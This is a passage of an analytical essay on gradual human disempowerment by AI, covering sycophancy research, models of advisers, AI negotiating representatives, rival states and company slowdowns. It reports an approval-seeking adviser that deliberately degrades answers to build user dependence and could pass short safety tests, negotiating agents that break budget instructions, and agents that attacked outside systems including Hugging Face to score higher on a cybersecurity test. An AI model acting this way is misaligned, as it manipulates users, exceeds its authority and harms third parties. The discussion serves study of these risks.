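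Sharma and colleagues studied only one company's product, Claude, and looked at each conversation separately. They did not compare Claude's responses with human advice. Friends and horoscopes also flatter people, and nobody knows whether Claude does so more or less often.

### From misled users to lost influence

Even if AI misleads millions of people, humanity does not necessarily lose influence. Suppose 10,000 voters would have divided evenly between two candidates, but bad advice makes each of them choose at random. This typically changes the margin by about a hundred votes. If the advice sends all of them to the same candidate, it changes the margin by 10,000. The AI has much influence over the election only in the second case, though the harm to each voter may be the same in both.

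A slight tilt in many people's opinions in the same direction could matter more than a few thousand severe delusions, and a study of severe cases would miss it. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. If most people wrote with the same few models, such shifts would add up.

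People could also lose influence without being misled. A worker might understand her situation perfectly, act on her own values and still have no bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the harms they measured, but they suggest one way the two might be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects the users' values less well, a growing part of the economy and culture will drift away from what people value.

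### An adviser that can only talk

People's reliance on AI may grow over many conversations, which a study of single conversations cannot measure. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this process mathematically. The AI in the model can only give advice, and the person is free to ignore it. At any time, she follows the advice in a fraction ε of her decisions and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each message, her reliance becomes

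(1 − *δ*)ε + *η*(1 − ε)

where *δ* is how quickly reliance fades and *η* is how strongly the message builds it. If *η* is always 0.05 and *δ* is 0.01, for example, she ends up following the advice about 83 per cent of the time.

Oberman's index of disempowerment measures how much less a person with an adviser can achieve than she could have achieved alone at the start, judged by her original goals. In an invented example, she could have achieved 100 alone at the start, but the advice has since led her into a worse position, from which she could achieve only 80 alone. Because she now relies on the adviser, she is guaranteed only 60, the result if its advice were as bad as possible. Its advice is fairly good, so she can expect 75. The index is therefore 25, made up of 20 for the worse position and 20 for the lost guarantee, minus 15 because the advice is better than the worst case. The index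 would be negative if the adviser helped her enough that she could expect more than 100.

The main result concerns an adviser that tries to win as much approval as possible. Users who rely on it more also approve of it more, so it may gain approval overall by giving slightly worse answers that build reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, such an answer lowers approval by 0.1 now, and the first one adds 0.01 in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, an answer that builds reliance in the first round adds a discounted total of about 0.097 over the other 14, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds, it adds about 0.102, so the adviser starts to make its user dependent. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the adviser would keep doing this for 64 rounds, until the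 user followed its advice nearly half the time.

A safety test before release could easily miss this, because the same AI with the same aims behaves well in short sessions and badly in long ones. Wiping its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. A firm cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee the user can lose. But neither measure reverses decisions she has already made, such as selling her house because the adviser persuaded her to. Both measures also make a good adviser less useful.

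An adviser that seeks its user's approval at her expense is disloyal to her, but it could be perfectly obedient to a company that wants satisfied customers. The model therefore describes a danger from one-to-one alignment when the principal is the company.

Oberman leaves changes in the user's goals for future work, although they are central to the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit. A woman who wanted to write novels might, after years of talking to an AI, prefer to read the ones it writes for her. She has lost a great deal by her original goals but nothing by her present ones. Judging her only by her original goals would be too strict, because people also change their goals for good reasons, such as education or friendship. A better index would have to distinguish these changes from manipulation, and there is no generally accepted way to do that.

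The model also covers only one person and one adviser. A government could in principle cap reliance for everyone, but Oberman points out that the officials in charge of the cap would take advice from AI as well.

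## A personal AI representative for every citizen

Oberman's adviser misleads its user because it puts her approval ahead of her interests. A loyal adviser would not mislead her, and if everyone had one, people might notice they were losing influence while they could still do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that advocate for people's interests, but don't expect this to be enough.

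Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that giving every human an AI representative would solve most of the problem. The representative would advise people on how to advance their interests, and act for them when they told it to. He proposed this in May 2025 in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, and argued along these lines in the online discussion of the 2025 paper.

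### Asking where things are heading

Greenblatt expects people to ask their AI what would happen under a proposed law or company structure, and to choose something else if the honest answer is that people would lose control. A shareholder's AI could warn her that shareholders were losing control of the company, and a voter's AI could warn him that elections would soon stop mattering. Both could then vote against the change. If a few organisations had already gone astray, everyone else could take them to court.

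A defender of the paper objected, much as Critch had, that companies cannot wait for people to make decisions. Greenblatt replied that people could let AI run the company and still ask from time to time whether they were losing control of it. He added that they wouldn't need to be public-spirited to do this, because shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their own power. He conceded that problems people can solve only by acting together might be harder.

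This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will lose influence without realising it. But people also have to want an honest answer. Another participant pointed out that if an AI became known for talking religious fundamentalists out of their faith, fundamentalists would stop using it. People with other cherished beliefs might do the same.

In the experiment *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from an AI that was better at the game than people are. More of them preferred an adviser (44 per cent) than a delegate that acted for them (19 per cent). But groups gained significantly more only when they could use the delegate, because people who received suggestions often changed or ignored them. A representative that acts for people may therefore serve them better than one that only advises them, but they have to hand over more of their decisions to it.

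Advice is also of little use to people who can't act on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal imagined a labourer who can't compete with robots, and whose representative understands his situation perfectly but has nothing to bargain with. The commenter thought the representatives would arrive too late, because people with more skill, time and money will get more out of AI while it is weak, and by the time skill no longer matters, most people will already have lost their economic value.

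Greenblatt shares some of this concern about timing. He wants people to get representatives early, and AI companies to release new models more often, so that the public's AI does not fall far behind what the companies use themselves.

### Sixty, twenty and twenty

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks whether companies and states will have AI representatives too. It would be strange if they didn't, since they can pay for them. He expects that everyone might get some minimum level of AI, but anyone who spends more on computing power will get a much stronger representative.

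Big companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can, but they can't hire anyone better than the best human, so a clever customer or a good local solicitor can sometimes beat them. AI removes that limit, and a customer with a cheap model will probably lose to a company using its best one. Companies may also gain more from AI than individuals do, because they now have to spread their thinking across many employees, who misunderstand one another and lose information.

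For the sake of argument, Kulveit supposes that individuals now have 60 per cent of the influence in the world, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. If AI makes individuals twice as effective and companies and states ten times as effective, individuals then have 60 × 2 = 120 units of influence, and companies and states have 200 each. The individuals' share falls to 120/520, or about 23 per cent.

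The table shows what happens with other multipliers, all of them invented.

| Individuals | Companies | States | Individuals' new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | ×1 | ×1 | 75% |
| ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | 60% |
| ×2 | ×3 | ×1 | 60% |
| ×2 | ×3 | ×3 | 50% |
| ×2 | ×10 | ×10 | 23% |

The split stays the same only if all three multipliers are equal. Individuals keep their 60 per cent if their multiplier is the average of the other two, as in the third row, where companies gain at the expense of states. If companies and states gain 1.5 times as much as individuals, individuals lose their majority. A smaller advantage has the same effect if it recurs with each new generation of AI. If companies and states gain 20 per cent more than individuals each time, the individuals' share falls below 20 per cent after ten generations.

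Individuals in the last row are twice as effective as before, so they might be quite happy with their representatives. But they have lost relative strength, which is what counts in a lawsuit or an election campaign.

Companies would not necessarily gain more from AI than individuals would. A landlord who already has a good lawyer gains a little from a better one, but a tenant who had no lawyer may gain a great deal from a competent AI. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) makes a similar point about public services. Agents that fill in forms and claim benefits would help poorer people most, because paperwork burdens them most. But companies would keep some advantages. The paper distinguishes between having an agent, how good the agent is, and how many someone can run, and a company could run thousands.

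The example also treats companies as separate from people, which is part of what Greenblatt disputes. If shareholders' representatives keep companies under control, the companies' 200 units belong to the shareholders. People as a whole would then have lost nothing to companies, though people without shares would have lost a lot.

Individuals won't all have the same multiplier either. Suppose the richest people start with half of the individuals' 60 per cent and can afford AI as good as any company's. They then have 300 units, everyone else has 60, and companies and states still have 200 each. Everyone else's share falls from 30 per cent to about 8. Kulveit's argument therefore gives more support to the prediction that most people will lose influence than to the prediction that everyone will.

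### What happens when unequal agents bargain

Kulveit thinks anyone who expects much from AI representatives should be extremely curious about how AIs of unequal power bargain. His group had to cut its experiments on this to almost nothing because it lacked funding, but other researchers have now run several such experiments.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without consulting the employee again. The agents agreed on prices for things like a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

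The researchers ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods only for the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents made in one of the all-Opus markets.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a difference of 12 or 13 per cent on an average price of about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

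People whom Haiku represented didn't notice that they had got worse deals. Employees saw their results from all four markets before they learned which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both parties, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have preferred Opus's results about one time in six.

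The participants may have cared more about getting a snowboard than about saving three dollars. They were also volunteers who worked for an AI company, and they had little at stake. People selling a house would surely check more carefully, but checking would be difficult in an ordinary market, where nobody can see what a stronger agent would have got. An honest representative could at least tell its owner that the other side had a better model.

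A 12 per cent difference in price can mean a much larger difference in what each side gains. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $25. At a price of $20, each gains $5. If the seller's stronger agent raises the price to $22.50, the seller gains $7.50 and the buyer $2.50. Both are still better off than if they hadn't traded, which may be why the deal seems fair to them.

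Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between AI agents, comparing equally strong pairs with pairs in which one agent was weaker. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more, while sellers with a weak agent received about 9.5 per cent less on average and 14 per cent less in the worst case. The agents had no human owners, so the experiment could not test whether people would notice that a weaker agent had got them a worse deal.

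Weak agents also disobeyed their instructions more often. One small model exceeded the buyer's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with under 2 per cent for the strong model. Some agents revealed the budget when the seller asked for it, despite instructions not to, and then accepted prices above the list price. Poorer people might therefore get representatives that were weaker and less faithful.

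Another experiment suggests that paying for a stronger model does not always secure a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, stronger ones got a larger share of the gains. Replacing a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Between companies, a model's strength did not reliably predict its share. Alibaba's best model was highly capable but kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

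The level of patience assigned to each agent mattered more than the model it used. A representative's owner can choose this setting for free, but so can the owner on the other side. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, perhaps because "aggressive" is vaguer than a numerical penalty for delay.

The weakest models Liang and Xu tested accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while mid-range models did so in 0.6 per cent and the best models never did. A simple automatic check on each contract would prevent most of these losses. So a guaranteed minimum standard could protect people from the worst deals, even if it didn't win them an equal share of the gains.

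These experiments support Kulveit's claim that better representation brings better results, but the advantage was far less than tenfold. They also concern trade, where either side can turn down a deal. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on tax demands or lawsuits, which a citizen can't opt out of.

### Representatives that join forces

If a better agent saves its owner $2.50 on each purchase and costs $1 more to run, everyone who can afford it will buy it, and the advantage will disappear. The advantage is more likely to last where a company can spread its costs across many customers. If a company spends $1 million working out the most profitable terms for a contract it offers to a million customers, the analysis costs $1 per customer. A customer who could save $5 by doing the same analysis would never spend $1 million on it.

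But a million customers could share the cost if they could organise. Kulveit doubts they will, because even if companies' AI were no stronger than anyone else's, their agents could share information and follow one strategy, while individuals' agents would serve owners with different goals. A commenter on Kulveit's post replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not have all the advantage.

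The commenter is probably right about the contract example. The customers want the same thing, and their representatives could find one another in seconds. Each customer would still be tempted to let the others pay, because better terms would benefit even those who hadn't paid. The representatives could agree that nobody pays unless, say, 300,000 others do, and that only those who pay get the new terms. People rarely make such agreements now because organising them takes more time and money than they are worth.

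The argument is weaker where people disagree. Most people want cheaper housing, for instance, but many don't want it built near them. Loyal representatives would oppose one another over where to build, while a property developer's agents would all work to get the same permit. The representatives might still agree on a compromise, such as paying the neighbours, but they would need someone to enforce it.

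### A parliament of equals

The inequality between representatives would matter less if they met on equal terms. Another commenter on Kulveit's post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, which they could adjust to their own values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. Helm-Burger (2024), in *Constituency-sized AI congress?*, had suggested a similar system in which personal agents debate until they find good compromises, and constituents then vote on them. The final vote matters because it lets people reject whatever the agents propose.

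The easiest way to make the agents equal is to run them all on the same model, but the agents may then express the model's opinions more than the citizens'. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins debates when the user is away. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 debates.

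Agents that wrote opinions from their notes tended to agree with one another. On a measure where 1 is the highest possible similarity, their opinions within a debate averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar.

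Debate may make this worse. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents assigned political positions drift towards their model's leanings as they argue. A parliament of such agents could therefore treat every citizen equally and still give most of the influence to whoever trained the model.

Users could correct this by checking what their agents said, but *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) reports that getting them to come back was very hard. The site emailed people the opinion they were most likely to disagree with. Low and Duys think more people would check if the debates decided anything important. That seems likely, but a real parliament would also give them far more to check.

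A personal AI representative's bargains might become too complicated to check. When a reader raised this problem, Helm-Burger replied that people could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic. A blunt agent is easier to supervise, but it would probably get its owner a worse deal from agents that still bargained strategically.

### Who would provide the representatives?

Each of these proposals relies on institutions that may themselves be losing their reasons to serve people.

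| Proposal | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Honest advisers that people pay for themselves | Companies willing to sell loyal AI, and votes and courts that still have force |
| A free representative for everyone | Public money, and a provider that keeps the AI loyal to its user |
| Models that outside firms can retrain for their customers | A regulator able to open up AI companies' models while preventing misuse |
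| Bargaining only between agents of similar ability | A trusted body that tests agents, and a rule that companies cannot evade |
| A parliament of equal AIs | One agent per person, a government that obeys the result, and a ban on stronger private AI |

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses free basic services and the matching of similar agents, but does not expect the problem to be easy to solve. It also points out that personal agents could do a great deal to reduce the tremendous power online platforms already have over their users. The commenter who proposed the parliament thought it would work only if somebody banned the private AI that would otherwise overwhelm it. Companies abroad would not have to obey one country's ban.

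Most of these proposals need a government that wants its citizens to keep their influence. Kulveit agrees, and thinks representatives would help only at the margin without "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". But he also argues that states will lose their reasons to empower citizens once they no longer need their taxes or service. A government could start by providing representatives that were loyal to their users, then require them to put the law first, and then change the law. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal thought this was likely, because the representatives would threaten everyone already in power.

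Another commenter replied that the people in power are not a single group. Parties, courts, companies and agencies compete, and some of them would gain by defending the AI representatives against the others. Japan already has a party, Team Mirai, that collects citizens' problems through an AI chatbot and turns them into law, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a July 2026 workshop. Such a party has a reason to listen to citizens as long as it needs their votes.

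Greenblatt would avoid relying on a single provider. He wants AI companies to give outside firms enough access to their models to retrain them, so that the firms can compete to offer the most loyal representative. Independent inspectors would check that the companies provided this access. This arrangement would make it harder for a government or an AI company to corrupt every representative at once. Customers would still have to tell a loyal representative from one that only seemed loyal, and the employees in Project Deal could not tell which of their agents had got them the better price.

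## Rival states whose leaders have truthful AI advisers

The heads of powerful states and AI companies will have better AI than ordinary citizens, and few people are better placed to act on its advice. If honest AI can keep anyone in control, it should keep these leaders in control. They could still all lose control if keeping people involved made a state fall behind its rivals and no leader could persuade the others to accept the same disadvantage.

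### What restraint costs

In the discussion of Critch's post on the Production Web, Christiano estimated how quickly an actor, such as a state, would fall behind if it spent more on people than everyone else did. In his example, the actor saves 95 per cent and the rest of the world saves 99 per cent. He thought the actor's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

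The exact figure depends on how saving turns into growth. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it saves, the actor grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, and ends up with 0.69 of its original share. Suppose instead that everyone's resources double in each round, after which the world consumes 1% of its total and the actor consumes 5% of its own. The world then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round, and the actor by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. The world needs about 13.5 rounds to grow 10,000-fold, and by then the actor has about 0.57 of its original share.

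In the second calculation, people consume part of everything they own, so slower growth changes the result greatly. If resources grow by 10 per cent in each round instead of doubling, 10,000-fold growth takes about 108 rounds, and the actor keeps about 1 per cent of its original share. So Christiano's conclusion holds only if the state pays for its people out of income. States mostly do, so 0.69 is probably the better figure.

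By that measure the state has become 6,900 times richer, and the 5 per cent it spends on its people is about 345 times its whole income at the start. Christiano added that taxes usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Countries with low taxes might gain on the others, but he expected this to be even slower and thought losses in war would matter much more.

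Restraint sets a state back far more if it slows growth itself. Suppose, for illustration, that two states start out equal, but one leaves its economy to AI and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other makes AI wait for people to approve important decisions and grows by 20 per cent. In under nine years, the slower state is half the size of the faster one. After about 35 years, the faster state has grown 10,000-fold and the slower one is only 6 per cent of its size. To fall behind this quickly by spending money on people, the slower state would have to consume about 31 per cent of its income while its rival consumed 1 per cent.

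Critch and Christiano disagreed about what disadvantage human involvement would bring. Christiano thought mainly of spending. An aligned AI can invest as well as any other and let its owners decide what to do with the proceeds, so he expected the cost of preserving human values to be far too small to matter unless alignment itself proved hard. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he thought powers that ignored human values would gain a real advantage early on, while several powers were developing AI quickly. In his story the disadvantage is slowness, and the directors stop supervising their AI because their meetings take too long.

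Christiano and Critch could both be right, because providing for people is different from consulting them. A state gives up little, as Christiano argues, if it lets AI run the factories and requires only that some of the output go to its citizens. It may give up more, as Critch argues, if it wants people to understand and approve what the factories do. Rivalry therefore threatens people's say in decisions much more than their standard of living, at least while somebody in authority still wants to provide for them.

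### Why a few strong states might hold back

Shulman thought leaders would stop an AI race before it killed them. When he wrote in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, together roughly 40 per cent of the world economy by his figures. They had an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. Governments this strong regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

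His argument requires only that AIs be aligned enough not to blatantly lie to their own governments about a coming catastrophe. Such advisers would tell leaders that all-out conflict or unregulated AI would probably kill them along with everyone else. They would also help governments detect and suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow them. Only a handful of governments would have to agree on a slowdown, and they could give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead of everyone else. For example, a bloc thirty times as large as its rival could grow by 20 per cent a year while the rival grew by 30 per cent, and would keep its lead for about 42 years.

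Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can prevent it. He also conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was more worried. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would drive humans extinct this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. Neither man derived his view from data, so these numbers mainly indicate how much they disagreed.

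Shulman compared the leaders' motives to those that have prevented nuclear war, and contrasted them with the altruism that countries need to deal with climate change. The comparison with nuclear war works well for the Production Web, which ends with everybody dead, but less well for a slow loss of influence. A president who expects to die in a nuclear war has a strong personal reason to avoid one. If citizens are expected to lose their bargaining power over thirty years, the president has much less personal reason to act, as with climate change.

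### When one side could win for good

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson's first argument for cooperation is that only a small number of people would have to take part. Few states lead in AI, and governments can regulate the few big AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, truthful AI will also help leaders understand the danger and draft an agreement. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would fail to coordinate once they knew they were about to lose power.

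The leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each of two leaders gets 3 per round if both show restraint, 2 if neither does, and 4 for racing ahead while the other holds back. As with the two boards and their check-ins, restraint can last if both leaders value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

This result assumes that the victim of a broken agreement can retaliate. A race for AI could have a last round, after which one side is too far ahead for the other to punish. Suppose that a leader who breaks the agreement has a probability *p* of gaining a permanent lead and receiving 4 in every later round, and otherwise receives 2. If *d* is the weight the leader puts on the next round, restraint is worthwhile only when

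*d*(1 − *p*) ≥ ½

When *d* is 0.9, the agreement survives if *p* is at most about 44 per cent. If *p* is 50 per cent or more, the agreement fails however patient the parties are.

An honest adviser makes a race less likely if a leader wrongly believes that a sprint would bring victory. But if the sprint would succeed, a loyal adviser has to say so, and truthful AI makes the race more likely. Davidson's argument is strongest where rivals are closely matched and expect to remain so, and weaker if AI can improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes permanent.

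### Dividing the gains

Even leaders who all want an agreement may disagree about its terms. A researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment pointed out, in reply to Davidson, that cooperation usually creates gains with no clearly correct division. Freezing both countries' AI programmes today would keep the United States ahead of China, while waiting for China to catch up first would mean the United States gave up its lead. Both countries might prefer either arrangement to an unlimited race and still fail to settle on one.

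Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI down that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes nearly the opposite view of bargaining tactics. She wants the two countries to keep safety talks separate from their economic contest and to use them to learn what the other fears and is doing about it.

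Some Chinese commentary supports Thorbecke's view. She reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A threat to restrict trade would seem to confirm that fear. But purely technical talks would not settle which country gets to be ahead, and the two governments will have to face that question before either gives up anything valuable.

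Leaders may also refuse a good deal because of who is offering it. Davidson, making the best case he can against his own view, mentions the conflicts between Israel and Palestine and between Russia and Ukraine. In these conflicts, each side believes the other has done terrible things, and both turn down agreements that seem to benefit them. Even if an AI adviser correctly calculates what its principal would gain from a compromise, it cannot make voters forgive the other side.

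### Inspecting a rival's AI

An agreement on AI also has to hold even if each side suspects the other of cheating. Davidson describes how attempts at inspection could end in deadlock. An American AI might need to examine all of a Chinese system's training data and code to check that nobody had hidden or faked anything. China would refuse, because the inspector could take its secrets back to the United States. China might relent if it could first check that the inspector was trustworthy, but that would require inspecting the American system, which the United States would refuse for the same reason.

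The two countries could perhaps build an inspector together and let it report only whether each side was complying. This would put fewer secrets at risk, but they would first have to trust each other enough to build it. Davidson adds that the strongest commitments would involve giving full military power to an AI that enforced them, which governments would be wary of doing.

Inspection is easier inside one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. In the second step,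 companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another, though some of this coordination would need government help to be legal. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

The last step is much harder, since evaluators from a rival state could be spies. Fudan University describes a report that proposes a conditional pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time and under the same conditions. The pause would depend on effective verification. According to the report, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

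### A war that starts in minutes

Truthful advice does little for leaders who have no time to hear it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, Critch tells a short story called Flash War. Two countries develop AI that monitors foreign weapons, such as nuclear arsenals or fleets of armed drones, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In version 1a, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically with total destruction. A system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

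In version 1b, human teams watch the systems, and each government publicly instructs its team to retaliate if it sees an attack. One system malfunctions and misinforms its team, and the resulting war again kills everyone. Critch argues that deterring major threats with major threats leads to the same result whether machines or people carry out the last step.

On 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

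The details of the agreement matter, because version 1b of Flash War would satisfy it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitoring system gives one false alarm a year. A system that retaliates automatically starts a war in the first year. If an officer has to confirm each attack before the system retaliates, and mistakes a false alarm for a real attack 1 per cent of the time, the chance of an accidental war within 50 years is about 40 per cent. If two officers have to confirm it and they judge independently, the chance drops to about 0.5 per cent. Humans are involved in both the second system and the third, despite the difference in risk. The officers also need to be free to doubt the system's warnings, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

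Another agreement might help more. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements in which both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. With a working channel, the country that received the false alarm could ask whether the attack was real, though it would still need enough time to ask and would have to believe the answer.

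A participant in the discussion of Critch's post proposed a version of Flash War that doesn't need a malfunction. Leaders delegate military strategy to AI systems that are honest and mostly aligned but less competent than everyone thinks. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats and sincerely persuade their principals that these will keep the peace. Both sides' threats are then triggered, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene safely.

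Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough for them to trust with nuclear weapons should also be good at forecasting a nuclear war, and would warn them. The participant answered that leaders might see an AI outperform people in many fields and assume it was equally good at strategy. Competition would discourage lengthy testing. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies.

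This objection to Shulman is a good one, because an honest adviser that underestimates the risk of war gives no warning. Forecasts of a war between AI-run armies would also be unusually hard to check, since nobody has fought one. Flash War shows that rivals with obedient AI could do something that none of them wanted, but it describes an abrupt catastrophe, so it supports only part of the case for gradual disempowerment. Critch's slower alternative is closer to the main argument. In it, two countries at war reluctantly build ever more lethal robots to target each other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. He notes that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to end it.

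### Talks between rivals who distrust each other

Events in 2026 give Shulman some support. The United States and China resumed official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had held a first dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting such limits. Trump met Xi that week, and China's account of the meeting included the hope that AI would stay "always under human control", according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). China's AI industry is also finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting in November produced the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described.

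Leaders can start to cooperate even while they compete hard and say in public that they won't cooperate. But they have not yet accepted a limit that would put either country at much of a disadvantage. A country can take part in a hotline and a series of meetings without slowing its AI programme. An agreement to leave some military decisions to people could put a country at a serious disadvantage if automated weapons turned out to be much faster. Whether either side keeps to the agreement after finding that out will be a real test of Shulman's argument.

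### Anthropic's six weeks

AI companies have also tried slowing down by themselves. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in terms of the game above, since each would like the others to slow down too.

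Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

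The delay probably does very little to slow AI as a whole, partly because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

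Amodei also wants a waiting period before companies use a new model to help develop the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) using the AI Futures Project's model, so its results are not an independent check on Lifland's.

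| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The first two columns are Lifland's estimates and the last is Gould and Bostock's. All of them assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period when AI increasingly builds its successors. Even so, the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two for safety research, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain much less.

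Anthropic may therefore have given up six weeks in a close race in exchange for two or three days that benefit everyone. Competitors find it hard to keep making such contributions alone. Anthropic also slowed down because of concerns about a model's security and alignment, so this is weak evidence about whether companies would slow down to preserve ordinary people's influence.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier,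 not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

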